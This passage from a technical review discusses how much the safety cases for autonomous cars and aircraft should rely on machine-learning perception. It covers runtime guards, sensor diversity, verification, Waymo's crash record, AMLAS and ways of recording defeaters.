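The map also depends partly on the detector, because Possatti and colleagues used the detector to find the lights for the map and then removed false and irrelevant entries by hand. They do not describe a systematic search for lights that the detector had missed. A light that is hard to detect could therefore be missing from the map too, and the car would have no reason to stop for it.

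The Tallinn robot might have ignored the illuminated advertisement if it had used such a map. It would still have relied entirely on the ML component to identify the colour of the light, because a map cannot show whether a light is red.

### Diverse sensors and shared causes

Using several different ML components also reduces reliance on any one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 0.9, a majority of them will detect an object with a probability of 0.991. They give the same figure for precision, but precision also depends on how common the objects are. If two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles and their errors are independent, both will miss the same vehicle with a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%.

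Now suppose some objects are of a type that is in none of the training sets, such as a new kind of electric scooter, and every sensor misses them. The sensors' individual miss rates stay at 10% and 15%, and their other errors are still independent.

| Objects that every sensor misses | Majority of five sensors misses | Both cameras miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

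A shared cause that affects only 1% of objects almost doubles the five sensors' combined miss rate. Adding more sensors would not help much, because the combined rate cannot fall below 1%. Testing each sensor alone would not reveal the problem, because the individual miss rates are the same in all three rows.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one neural network on camera data and another on data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They recorded which of the networks found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The miss rates below follow from their results.

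| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar's miss rate is 15.6%, and adding the camera cuts this to 5.2%. But when the lidar network misses a nearby object, the camera network also misses it one time in three. Using the camera's average miss rate for *g* would put this at less than one time in five. The rates for pedestrians are high partly because they include distant people, single images and slightly misplaced boxes. Distance is also a shared cause of misses, because it makes people harder for both sensors to detect.

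Errors can also be dependent in conventional software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, report that experiments with such software repeatedly found smaller gains from diversity than would be expected if errors were independent. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because they find the same parts of the problem difficult. The paper recommends that developers vary the training data, model type and software tools, and measure how often failures coincide.

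Some causes of failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay images before the system combines them, and calibration errors that shift objects to the wrong place while each sensor appears to work normally. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of protection. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers.

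The system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either of two sensors detects something, it misses fewer objects but responds to the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect, and a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between only two sensors. An experimental golf cart in *Mitigating potential deviations* measured distance with a lidar and a stereo camera. Its designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check.

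A system can also compare each sensor's readings with a prediction from its model of the surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues explain in their templates how the pattern of disagreement can suggest the cause. A single unexpected reading may be a sensor error. If all the forward-facing cameras disagree with the prediction, the sun may be dazzling them, and if most sensors disagree, something has probably changed on the road. When the system cannot distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, it can keep both possibilities in the model and choose an action that is safe for either. The model may use ML to predict how objects will move, which can reintroduce some reliance on ML.

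### Three monitors for a landing system

Dario and colleagues tested how much guards can help a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They trained a small neural network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true position.

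They compared three monitors:

- The *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the approved range for a landing.
- The *image monitor* measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and the amount of variation in the image, and rejects values that were extreme or absent in the training images.
- The *network monitor* compares values from inside the network with those it produced for correct detections during training.

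The first two are environment guards and the last is a health guard. The final column of the table follows from the published results.

| Monitors | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
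| Operating conditions and network | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. Using all three halves the number of wrong results that reach the rest of the system, to 10.5% of all images. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Rejecting 41% at random would have been not much worse, reducing the accepted errors to 12.0% of all images. Almost 18% of the results that pass all three monitors are still wrong.

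The network monitor was the most selective, since 38% of the results it rejected were wrong, compared with about 22% for each of the other monitors. This comparison slightly understates the value of the operating-conditions monitor, whose purpose is to keep the system within its approved limits even when the network might work correctly outside them.

A second experiment added blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness to the test images. For several of these, the image monitor let no errors through, but only because it rejected every image. That was reasonable for the strongest noise, which caused errors in 82% of images. With the weakest noise, the monitor still rejected 99.8% of the images, though only 32% of the results were wrong. With a medium "frosted glass" blur, it missed most errors, catching only 6 of the 39 in every 100 images.

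Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. They tested simple monitors on one small network and judged each image separately, so better designs may do much better. But a developer who wanted to use such monitors to reduce reliance on the network would have to show that *g* is far below one half.

### False interventions, undetected errors and guards that use ML

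A false intervention can itself be a hazard. If a car's guard makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in one check in 100,000, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours. If one in 1,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, the guard will cause a collision roughly every 2,800 hours. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too often among the defeaters for this architecture, and recommend analysing the balance between missed and false interventions for the whole system. Frequent interventions could also tempt an operator to switch the guard off. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe came from the same worry about false alarms.

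Making the guard less sensitive leaves more errors undetected, and even a perfect guard does not react to errors inside the permitted region. A drone can stay within its fence and still hit a tree. A distance reading that jumps between 20 and 40 metres may be badly wrong even though both values are plausible. A guard therefore supports only the claim that the system stays within its limits. If the permitted region contains dangerous states, the safety case still relies on the ML component to avoid them.

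In their template, Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using an ML-based guard to catch these remaining errors, because the safety case needs more confidence in the guard than in the component it monitors, and ML may make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify. An ML guard trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs as the component.

However, conventional guards can be too crude to be useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes their limited performance as a major bottleneck. It proposes letting a verifiable guard use the outputs of ML components, and derives formal conditions under which the safety guarantees still hold. In a simple version of this idea, the ML output can add obstacles to the guard's list but never remove them, so an ML error may cause an unnecessary stop but cannot cancel a necessary one.

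A guard can also depend on ML if ML is used to set its limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees, a form of ML that produces readable rules, to refine the conditions for the self-parking car from simulation data. In one published example, a rule excludes speeds above 44 km/h in certain light and visibility, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h in the same light and visibility if less than 1.84 centimetres of rain falls per hour. The two rules therefore contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry day. A reviewer can find this contradiction by reading the rules, but could not find one by reading a neural network.

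## Whether to minimise reliance on ML or to assure the ML itself

Guards reduce reliance on an ML component, while better data, training and testing make claims about the component easier to support. Most developers do some of both, but engineers disagree about which should carry most of the weight when a failure could kill someone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report they last updated in June 2025, call the two positions "dependability" and "trustworthiness". They favour dependability, for three reasons:

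1. Very high confidence in a critical component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, because testing alone cannot provide that confidence.
2. Nobody can understand an ML component in this way, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples.
3. Engineers can guard the ML component with simpler components that they do understand.

They conclude that a safety case should rely on ML as little as possible. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin similarly, by building protection around it.

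The trustworthiness position is that engineers can justify claims about the ML component itself through careful choice of data, training, verification and monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between minimising reliance on ML and this position, based on how much "credit" a safety case takes for the ML. It ranges from no credit to treating the ML as fully assured.

The dependability position is attractive because it can reduce the testing that the learned software needs. As an invented example, suppose a car may cause at most one fatal crash in a billion miles. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion miles without a fatal crash. If the car has an emergency guard that fails in only one in 10,000 dangerous situations, the learned driving software could create a dangerous situation once every 100,000 miles and the car would still meet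 the target, even if every guard failure were fatal. About 300,000 miles of testing without a dangerous situation would support the claim that the software stays within that rate.

The safety case still relies partly on the ML, since software that created a dangerous situation every mile would cause a fatal crash every 10,000 miles even with the guard. But a developer can now test the claim about the ML. As with the shuttle's radar, the hard part is showing that the guard works this well in the situations this particular software creates.

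### The case for assuring the ML

The best argument for the trustworthiness position is that there is no conventional alternative to ML for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb, so developers should support their claims about ML as well as possible. AMLAS sets out how to do this from the first requirement to the finished product.

Paterson and colleagues show what this involves for their stop-sign detector. The developers train many candidate models, discard those that fail the safety requirements, and choose the remaining model that best balances missed signs against false alarms. People independent of the developers then test the chosen model on images it has never processed. They look for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The car's computer may need a compressed model, with parameters stored less precisely, so the engineers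 repeat the tests on that computer.

Other teams have used AMLAS on real problems. One applied it to a program that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors, ML developers and safety engineers together defined unsafe treatments and turned them into requirements, some of which constrained how the model learned. Another team used AMLAS for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A third applied it to a program that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, this team discovered that the program could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they revised their hazard analysis.

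These cases show that the method is usable and can find problems that a test score would miss, but they don't show how low a failure rate it can justify. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, justify the requirements on data from a safety perspective, and check that the evidence remains valid throughout a product's life. Training sets are also now so large that developers often use another AI system to label them, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider such labels high quality.

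### Whether experience on the road can replace understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to relying on tests alone starts from the rule that if a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without one. An operator whose fleet doubled its total mileage every year would therefore have only about an even chance of getting through the next year without the type of failure it had so far avoided.

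Understanding the design improves the prediction. If engineers are 95% confident that the system contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* hours likely. A manufacturer can use this to "bootstrap" to a strict target. It might need confidence for a billion hours over the product's lifetime, but only for 100,000 hours in the first year, when few copies are in use. About 10,000 hours of tests would be enough for that first year, and each year of safe operation would then support confidence in the next.

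Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it when engineers have good grounds for confidence beforehand, but notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the early risk must already be tolerable, and that experience then lowers the estimated risk further. The initial confidence is hard to justify for a trained model (Section 6).

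Driverless taxis now provide extensive experience to compare with this argument. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
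|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be luck. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the observed rate, but it would still be about 85% below the human rate.

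An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found a similar reduction in injuries. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few data, the rate was 4% higher. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Unnecessary braking may still cause some collisions, but not enough to make rear-end crashes more common than they are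 for human drivers.

The record is much less informative about deaths. By the classical test described in Section 6, a car must drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's total is just below that, and the company does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

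Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect driverless cars to be far safer than human drivers. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even 320 people a year in Germany, a tenth of the present number of road deaths. They therefore think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. American drivers have a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles. To show a rate 100 times lower from driving data alone, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash, over 100 times Waymo's total mileage.

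The record also combines many versions of the software, covers only surface streets, and comes from cities with little snow. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. A new software version or a move to motorways would need its own evidence.

Waymo argues in its safety case, before it releases each version, that its cars are safe enough. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether its process works, not to make that argument. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited how it manages the safety case, from writing claims to finding evidence. The auditors read the company's policies, interviewed staff, and found that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard for assurance cases. This is evidence of an orderly process, but an auditor can confirm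 that a company manages its claims properly without establishing that each claim is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore right about the strictest targets, which no existing fleet could demonstrate by driving. But Waymo's record is strong evidence that a vehicle that depends on ML for perception can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. It is weaker evidence about the ML alone, because the record also depends on a separate layer that checks the software's plans and on remote staff whom the car can ask for information.

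### How far engineers can understand a neural network

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a neural network has a particular property. They choose a set of inputs and a property that should hold for all of them, such as "the output remains 'stop sign'", and a program searches the set for an input that breaks the property. If the program proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the set, including untested ones.

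The search becomes difficult as networks grow. Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and output the larger of that sum and zero, so each unit has two cases. A network with 20 such units has up to about a million combinations of cases, and one with 300 has up to about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these techniques did not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

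Proofs have been most useful for showing that small changes to an input do not change the answer. But changes that are small when measured in pixels may have little to do with what happens on a street (see Section 1). Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that instead defines the changes by a real condition, such as fog. Engineers model the fog mathematically, with a number ε for its thickness, and combine the model with the network. They can then prove that no fog thinner than ε will make the network misclassify any image in the verification set.

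In their illustration, the stop-sign detector stops meeting its requirement when ε exceeds 0.5. If fog in the operational design domain never gets that thick, the developer has a good argument that the detector can cope with fog. But the proof covers only the images in the set, and it assumes that the mathematical fog resembles real fog. The detector might fail on a sign outside the set in much thinner fog.

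Faster verification programs would solve only part of the problem. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that large perception networks also lack a formal specification. A program can prove that a network's answer stays the same, but proving the answer correct would require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report makes the same objection to work on robustness, because a safety case needs accurate perception and a network can be consistently wrong. Researchers have verified some aspects of lane detection, but conventional software can also detect lanes.

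The claim that nobody can understand ML well enough is convincing for a network that interprets street scenes. It is less convincing for a small network that receives a few numbers, such as the speed and distance of another aircraft, and has to meet a requirement that engineers can write as a formula. A proof that such a network meets its requirement could justify a strong claim even if nobody can explain what each parameter does. A developer who wants to rely on ML in a safety case would do well to begin with components of this kind.

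### What a guard needs in order to work

A guard needs information about the world to check whether an action is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this information into a local model, which records the road layout and the positions of nearby people and vehicles, and a domain model, which predicts how they will move. Engineers can write a good domain model from physics and traffic rules, but a car in traffic usually gets its local model from ML perception. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, even a carefully verified guard will approve a path through that pedestrian.

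Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures on this basis. The table gives six of them.

| Protection for the main ML system | Source of the guard's local model | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not assured |
| Check on planned actions | The main system's ML perception | Not assurable |
| Check on planned actions | Separate ML perception | Not assurable, though probably safer |
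| Check on planned actions | One local model built from several different ML perception systems | Weakly assured |
| Conventional emergency guard | Simple sensors and conventional software | Assured if it covers the hazards, but may intervene crudely |
| Emergency guard and a check on planned actions | Simple sensors for the guard, several ML perception systems for the check | Assured by the guard, which should have to act less often |

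All the arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby call assured end in a conventional guard, such as automatic emergency braking in a car. They think engineers could give strong assurance for emergency braking under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. But they cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and report that existing emergency brakes did nothing in tests to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. The earlier calculation assumed a guard that fails once in 10,000 dangerous situations, an assumption that would be hard to justify for such a device.

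One reply to this objection is that a guard may not need to know how the danger arose. Crashes have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. The guard would still have to choose the right response every time, and the report leaves open whether anyone can show that it would.

A crude guard may also force the main software to avoid a manoeuvre that it calculates to be both safe and best, because the guard would react to it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing a second ML system between the main software and the guard, as nuclear power stations place a "limitation system" between normal control and emergency shutdown. If the main software classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the guard would brake hard at the last moment. The intermediate system, which treats every unidentified object as a possible hazard, could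 move the car into another lane earlier. Its developers would only have to show that it makes emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable.

They also suggest having several emergency guards for different conditions, such as a radar-based brake for city traffic and a camera-based speed limiter for highways. Another component would have to detect the current conditions and select the guard. Detecting conditions seems simpler than recognising everything on the road, but the selector might also need ML, and a wrong choice would switch off the protection the car needed.

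Developers have the most freedom to avoid these problems before they settle on a design. An autonomous shuttle on an isolated track does not need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, so a conventional guard may be enough. Conventional guards cover only part of the danger for a taxi on public streets.

### One learned model from camera to steering

The design of the main system determines where engineers can place a guard. In a conventional pipeline, one part of the software lists the objects on the road, another predicts their movement, and a third plans the car's path. Engineers can add a guard to check each result before the next part uses it. In a pure "end-to-end" design, a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, so there may be no list of objects or planned path to check.

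End-to-end designs have advantages over pipelines. A pipeline passes on only the information its designers chose to include, while a single network can use anything in the image, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. A developer can also improve the whole system by training it on more driving, without redesigning the connections between its parts. Waymo itself has reduced the number of separate models in its cars, and Waymo (2026) says this has let the company benefit from the same improvements with scale that transformed language models.

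Waymo does not use a pure end-to-end design, because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), large "teacher" models train smaller "student" models that can run in the car. A separate validation layer checks each trajectory the learned driver proposes, and Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable for expanding its driverless service safely.

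A trajectory is easier to check than a steering command. A command to turn the wheels by two degrees covers only the next moment, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the network does afterwards. A trajectory gives the car's intended position over a longer period, so a guard can compare it with the predicted positions of other road users. A developer can therefore train most of the system as one model and still have a guard usefully check its output, as long as that output is a trajectory.

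Waymo's criticism of its rivals also serves its commercial interests. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks, since even the best AI models still produce false information and a car cannot try again. Axios points out that if the simpler approach worked, newer companies could get on the road faster and Waymo would lose its head start. Crash rates cannot yet show which approach is safer, because Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

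Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's classification it cannot provide strong assurance without a conventional guard behind it. How much it helps depends on the source of its information. If it used the same list of objects as the learned driver, it could catch a path that cut too close to a listed cyclist, but it would miss a path into a cyclist who had not been detected.

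### Predictive processing

Since most guards for road vehicles depend on perception, Bloomfield and Rushby also look for a better way to build the local model. Ordinary perception software works from effects to causes: it starts with an image and infers which objects produced it. They suggest reversing this through "predictive processing", a theory of human perception. The system uses its local model to predict what the sensors will detect next, compares the prediction with the readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

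They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. In its simplest form, the filter calculates:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* and *R* are the variances of the prediction and the sensor reading, which measure how uncertain each one is. Suppose the system predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a sensor with a typical error of 1 metre gives a distance of 21 metres. Then *P* is 0.25, *R* is 1 and *K* is 0.2, so the new estimate is 20.2 metres. The estimate moves only slightly towards the reading because the prediction is less uncertain. Predictive processing extends this idea from single numbers to whole scenes, for which the mathematics is much harder.

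A large difference between prediction and reading is called a "surprise". In the example, the two should normally differ by about 1.1 metres, so a reading of 26 metres would be a surprise. A slower process then looks for an explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that has been tracking a vehicle ahead when the vehicle suddenly disappears. One explanation might be that something undetected is blocking the view, such as a white truck against pale clouds. The slower process would add a possible truck to the local model, direct the sensors to look for it, and move the car into another lane as a precaution. A Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020 suggested this example.

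This approach might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A system built around prediction would have kept her in its local model as an object moving steadily across the road, whatever label the sensors gave her.

There is little evidence that predictive processing would make cars safer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended it for autonomous systems in a 2024 paper, but they included no test results and treated assured perception as a long-term challenge. Even if the theory explained human perception well, that would not show that engineers could reproduce it in a car or assure the result. In their own design, Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance for the ML parts and keep a conventional emergency guard as a backup.

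Using surprises as a warning also fails if the local model contains no pedestrian and the detector persistently misses one who is there, because the prediction and the reading then agree. The 12-image rule for the aircraft sign detector failed because of the same type of persistent miss. The system could avoid this problem by predicting the raw image instead of the detector's output, but it would then need a model that can predict realistic street scenes, which would probably be another large neural network. Predictive processing therefore looks more useful for noticing that an object has vanished or moved strangely than for finding one that was never detected.

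### Where the two positions meet

The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems such as cars need both approaches, because their guards often depend on ML to perceive the surroundings. They expect each ML-based guard to have a simpler guard of its own, until the last guard is conventional software. AMLAS also requires monitoring in operation, and the wider system must be able to switch to another component or mode if the ML component stops meeting its requirements.

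Both sides also object to judging a model in isolation. Paterson and colleagues criticise ML developers for asking whether the technology is safe instead of whether the system that contains it is safe, and say that AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call for a similar shift from "safe AI" to the "safe use of AI". But they are harsher here than in their longer report, writing that attempts to make AI trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. They want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk systems.

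The remaining dispute is mainly over how strict a claim about ML a safety case may contain. Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak" assurance for failure rates of about 10⁻³, "modest" for 10⁻⁶ and "strong" for 10⁻⁹. A developer can test an ML component directly against a rate of 10⁻³, although choosing representative tests is still demanding. Neither AMLAS nor any driverless fleet has produced evidence that would justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ for ML perception alone. The disagreement is over the rates in between, where an AMLAS user would point to good data, independent verification and monitoring, and Bloomfield and Rushby would ask why these should be expected to lower the failure rate that far.

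For a driverless taxi with an AI-based validation layer, an AMLAS user would want a separate safety case for the layer's ML, with its own requirements and test data. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead want a conventional emergency guard behind the layer, and evidence of how many of the taxi's hazards that guard can handle.

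## Recording the reliance decision in the safety case

Whether developers limit their reliance on ML or concentrate on assuring it, they have to record in the safety case how much it relies on the ML component and why, so that reviewers can find the decision and challenge it. If the reasons are scattered across a hazard analysis and a test report, and some were never written down, nobody can tell which still hold after a change.

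### The AMLAS scoping argument

AMLAS begins the safety case for an ML component with a GSN diagram of seven nodes, which developers fill in for their own system. The last column of the table below fills it in for the aircraft sign detector from Section 4.

| Node | General content | For the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 (top claim) | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | The detector does so on the taxiways where crews may use it |
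| C1.1 (context) | The operating environment | Approved airports, weather, light and sign designs |
| C1.2 (context) | The system and its architecture | Camera, braking controller, cockpit warnings and pilot, with no backup for the detector |
| C1.3 (context) | The ML component | The network, the image processing and the rule for confirming a sign |
| C1.4 (context) | The allocated safety requirements | Leave fewer than one sign in 5,000 unconfirmed |
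| A1.1 (assumption) | The system safety process identified these requirements correctly | The safety assessment was right to rate a missing alert as minor |
| S1.1 (strategy) | Argue separately about development and deployment | How engineers trained and tested the network, and how it performs in the aircraft |

Most of the reliance decision is in C1.4. Its limit of one in 5,000 is this lenient only because a pilot also looks for signs, but the node contains only the requirement. The reason belongs in the system description and in the safety assessment behind A1.1.

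Under assumption A1.1, AMLAS takes the system requirements as correct. Hawkins and colleagues say the overall safety case should support this assumption with a full argument and evidence. Without that support, the top claim could be true and still not be enough. If an airline began to let pilots read checklists while taxiing, the detector could still meet its requirement, but the requirement would be too weak.

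The context nodes usually refer to documents. Paterson and colleagues give "System and architecture report 2.04" as an example for C1.2, so a reviewer would have to open that report to learn what else protects the system. They also advise safety engineers and ML developers to work out the context together, since a mistaken assumption about the environment could invalidate the safety case.

### Why the sub-claims are enough

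Suppose the aircraft's safety case claims that crews very rarely pass a No Entry sign by mistake (*C*). It supports this with two sub-claims: pilots see nearly all signs (*A*), and the system alerts them to nearly all signs (*B*). Both could be true without making *C* true. The author therefore needs a side claim (*W*) that justifies the step:

if *W* is true, then *A* and *B* together imply *C*

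Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots miss one sign in 1,000 and the system misses one in 5,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in five million. But if low sun often dazzles the pilot and the camera together, the system might miss a tenth of the signs that pilots miss. Both would then miss one sign in 10,000, which is 500 times as many, although neither sub-claim has changed. *W* has to rule out this possibility and also state that pilots look just as carefully when they have the system.

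*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous form of CAE, combines a small set of permitted reasoning steps with strict side conditions, and predicts that this will eliminate many errors "by construction". These restrictions can prevent an author from leaving out *W*, but only tests in low sun can show whether *W* is true.

The AMLAS diagram for translating the requirements includes a separate claim, similar to a side claim, that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements.

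### Contracts between the component and the rest of the system

An assume-guarantee contract sets out what a component will do if certain conditions hold. Pai describes earlier work on pedestrian detection that used such contracts in safety cases. The ML component had to meet numerical performance requirements as long as its inputs satisfied certain assumptions.

The sign detector's guarantee would be its limit of one unconfirmed sign in 5,000. Its assumptions would be the ones Pai makes about the detector's inputs, such as images from a working camera. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the detector has not broken its contract. Each assumption needs a matching guarantee from another part of the system. For example, the team responsible for image processing can guarantee that its software does not distort the signs. But no part of the aircraft can guarantee Pai's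 assumption that no other object looks like a No Entry sign. The safety case has to show that assumption as unsupported until someone surveys the approved airports or tests the detector with similar signs.

Writing out both sides can also reveal circular reasoning. An airline might decide that pilots can look for signs less often because the aircraft has a detector, even though the detector's target depends on pilots looking for them. Neither the pilot nor the detector would then be fully responsible for finding signs.

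### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. Suppose crews report that the detector missed the same sign on five evenings, each time with the sun low behind it. If the safety case covers that taxiway at that hour, the reports are direct evidence against its claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), written for Dstl, suggests addressing such a defeater with a negated sub-claim, which here would be "The detector does not persistently miss signs with the sun behind them". To support it, engineers would probably have to improve the detector first. They could also narrow the original claim by excluding low sun from the approved conditions.

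An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, even though the claim may be true. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the developers split individual video frames at random between the training and test sets. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network was trained on near-copies of its test images. Its recall may be 90%, but the test cannot show this. The developers have to repeat the test with approaches that contributed no frames to the training set.

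Some doubts remain after all reasonable work. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers must defeat or mitigate each defeater, or record it as a residual doubt. The people who approve the system must explicitly accept each residual doubt as a risk.

Safety case authors who believe in their system tend to overlook reasons it might fail. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends countering this bias by searching for defeaters and writing counter-claims, or even a whole counter-case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from publicly available safety cases into types. These types could serve as prompts for the search, but the paper leaves validating the taxonomy with users to future work.

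A vague defeater is hard to answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." After reviewing 46 papers, they designed a form for recording what a defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers respond. The form also has space for assumptions, the limits of the response and any remaining risk.

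One example card concerns a drone that combines radar, camera images and radio reports from other aircraft. The safety case assumed that several sensors would provide redundancy, but combining them when they were poorly calibrated amplified their shared errors, which undercuts the argument from redundancy. The card also records delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, which is evidence against the claim itself. The developers' response is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which is not possible on every airframe. This might deal with glare, but the card also lists radar clutter as a cause. A reviewer can notice this gap quickly because the causes and the response are on the same card.

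### A reliance record for the sign detector

AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and diagrams, but none is devoted to the reliance decision. A one-page record could set out the decision in one place. The illustrative record below is based on Pai's analysis. Pai sets requirements but does not test a network against them, so the record lists the evidence someone would still have to collect.

| Entry | Content |
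|---|---|
| Alert claim | The crew receive an alert when they approach a No Entry sign, with at most one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours. |
| Aircraft claim | The crew keep the aircraft out of restricted areas, with or without an alert. |
| What rests on the network | Finding the signs for the alert. No other part of the system would notice a missed sign. |
| What rests on the pilot | Looking for signs without help and slowing down near them. The network's target is acceptable only because the pilot does this. |
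| Assumptions | The camera works and stays calibrated. Nothing else at the approved airports looks like a No Entry sign. Pilots are as watchful with the system as without it. |
| Evidence needed | About 15,000 independent approaches without an unconfirmed sign, with separate results for glare, rain and darkness. A simulator study of how well pilots look for signs with and without the system. |
| Remaining doubts | The network may miss one particular sign every time. Glare may affect the pilot and the camera together. The target does not allow for false alerts. |
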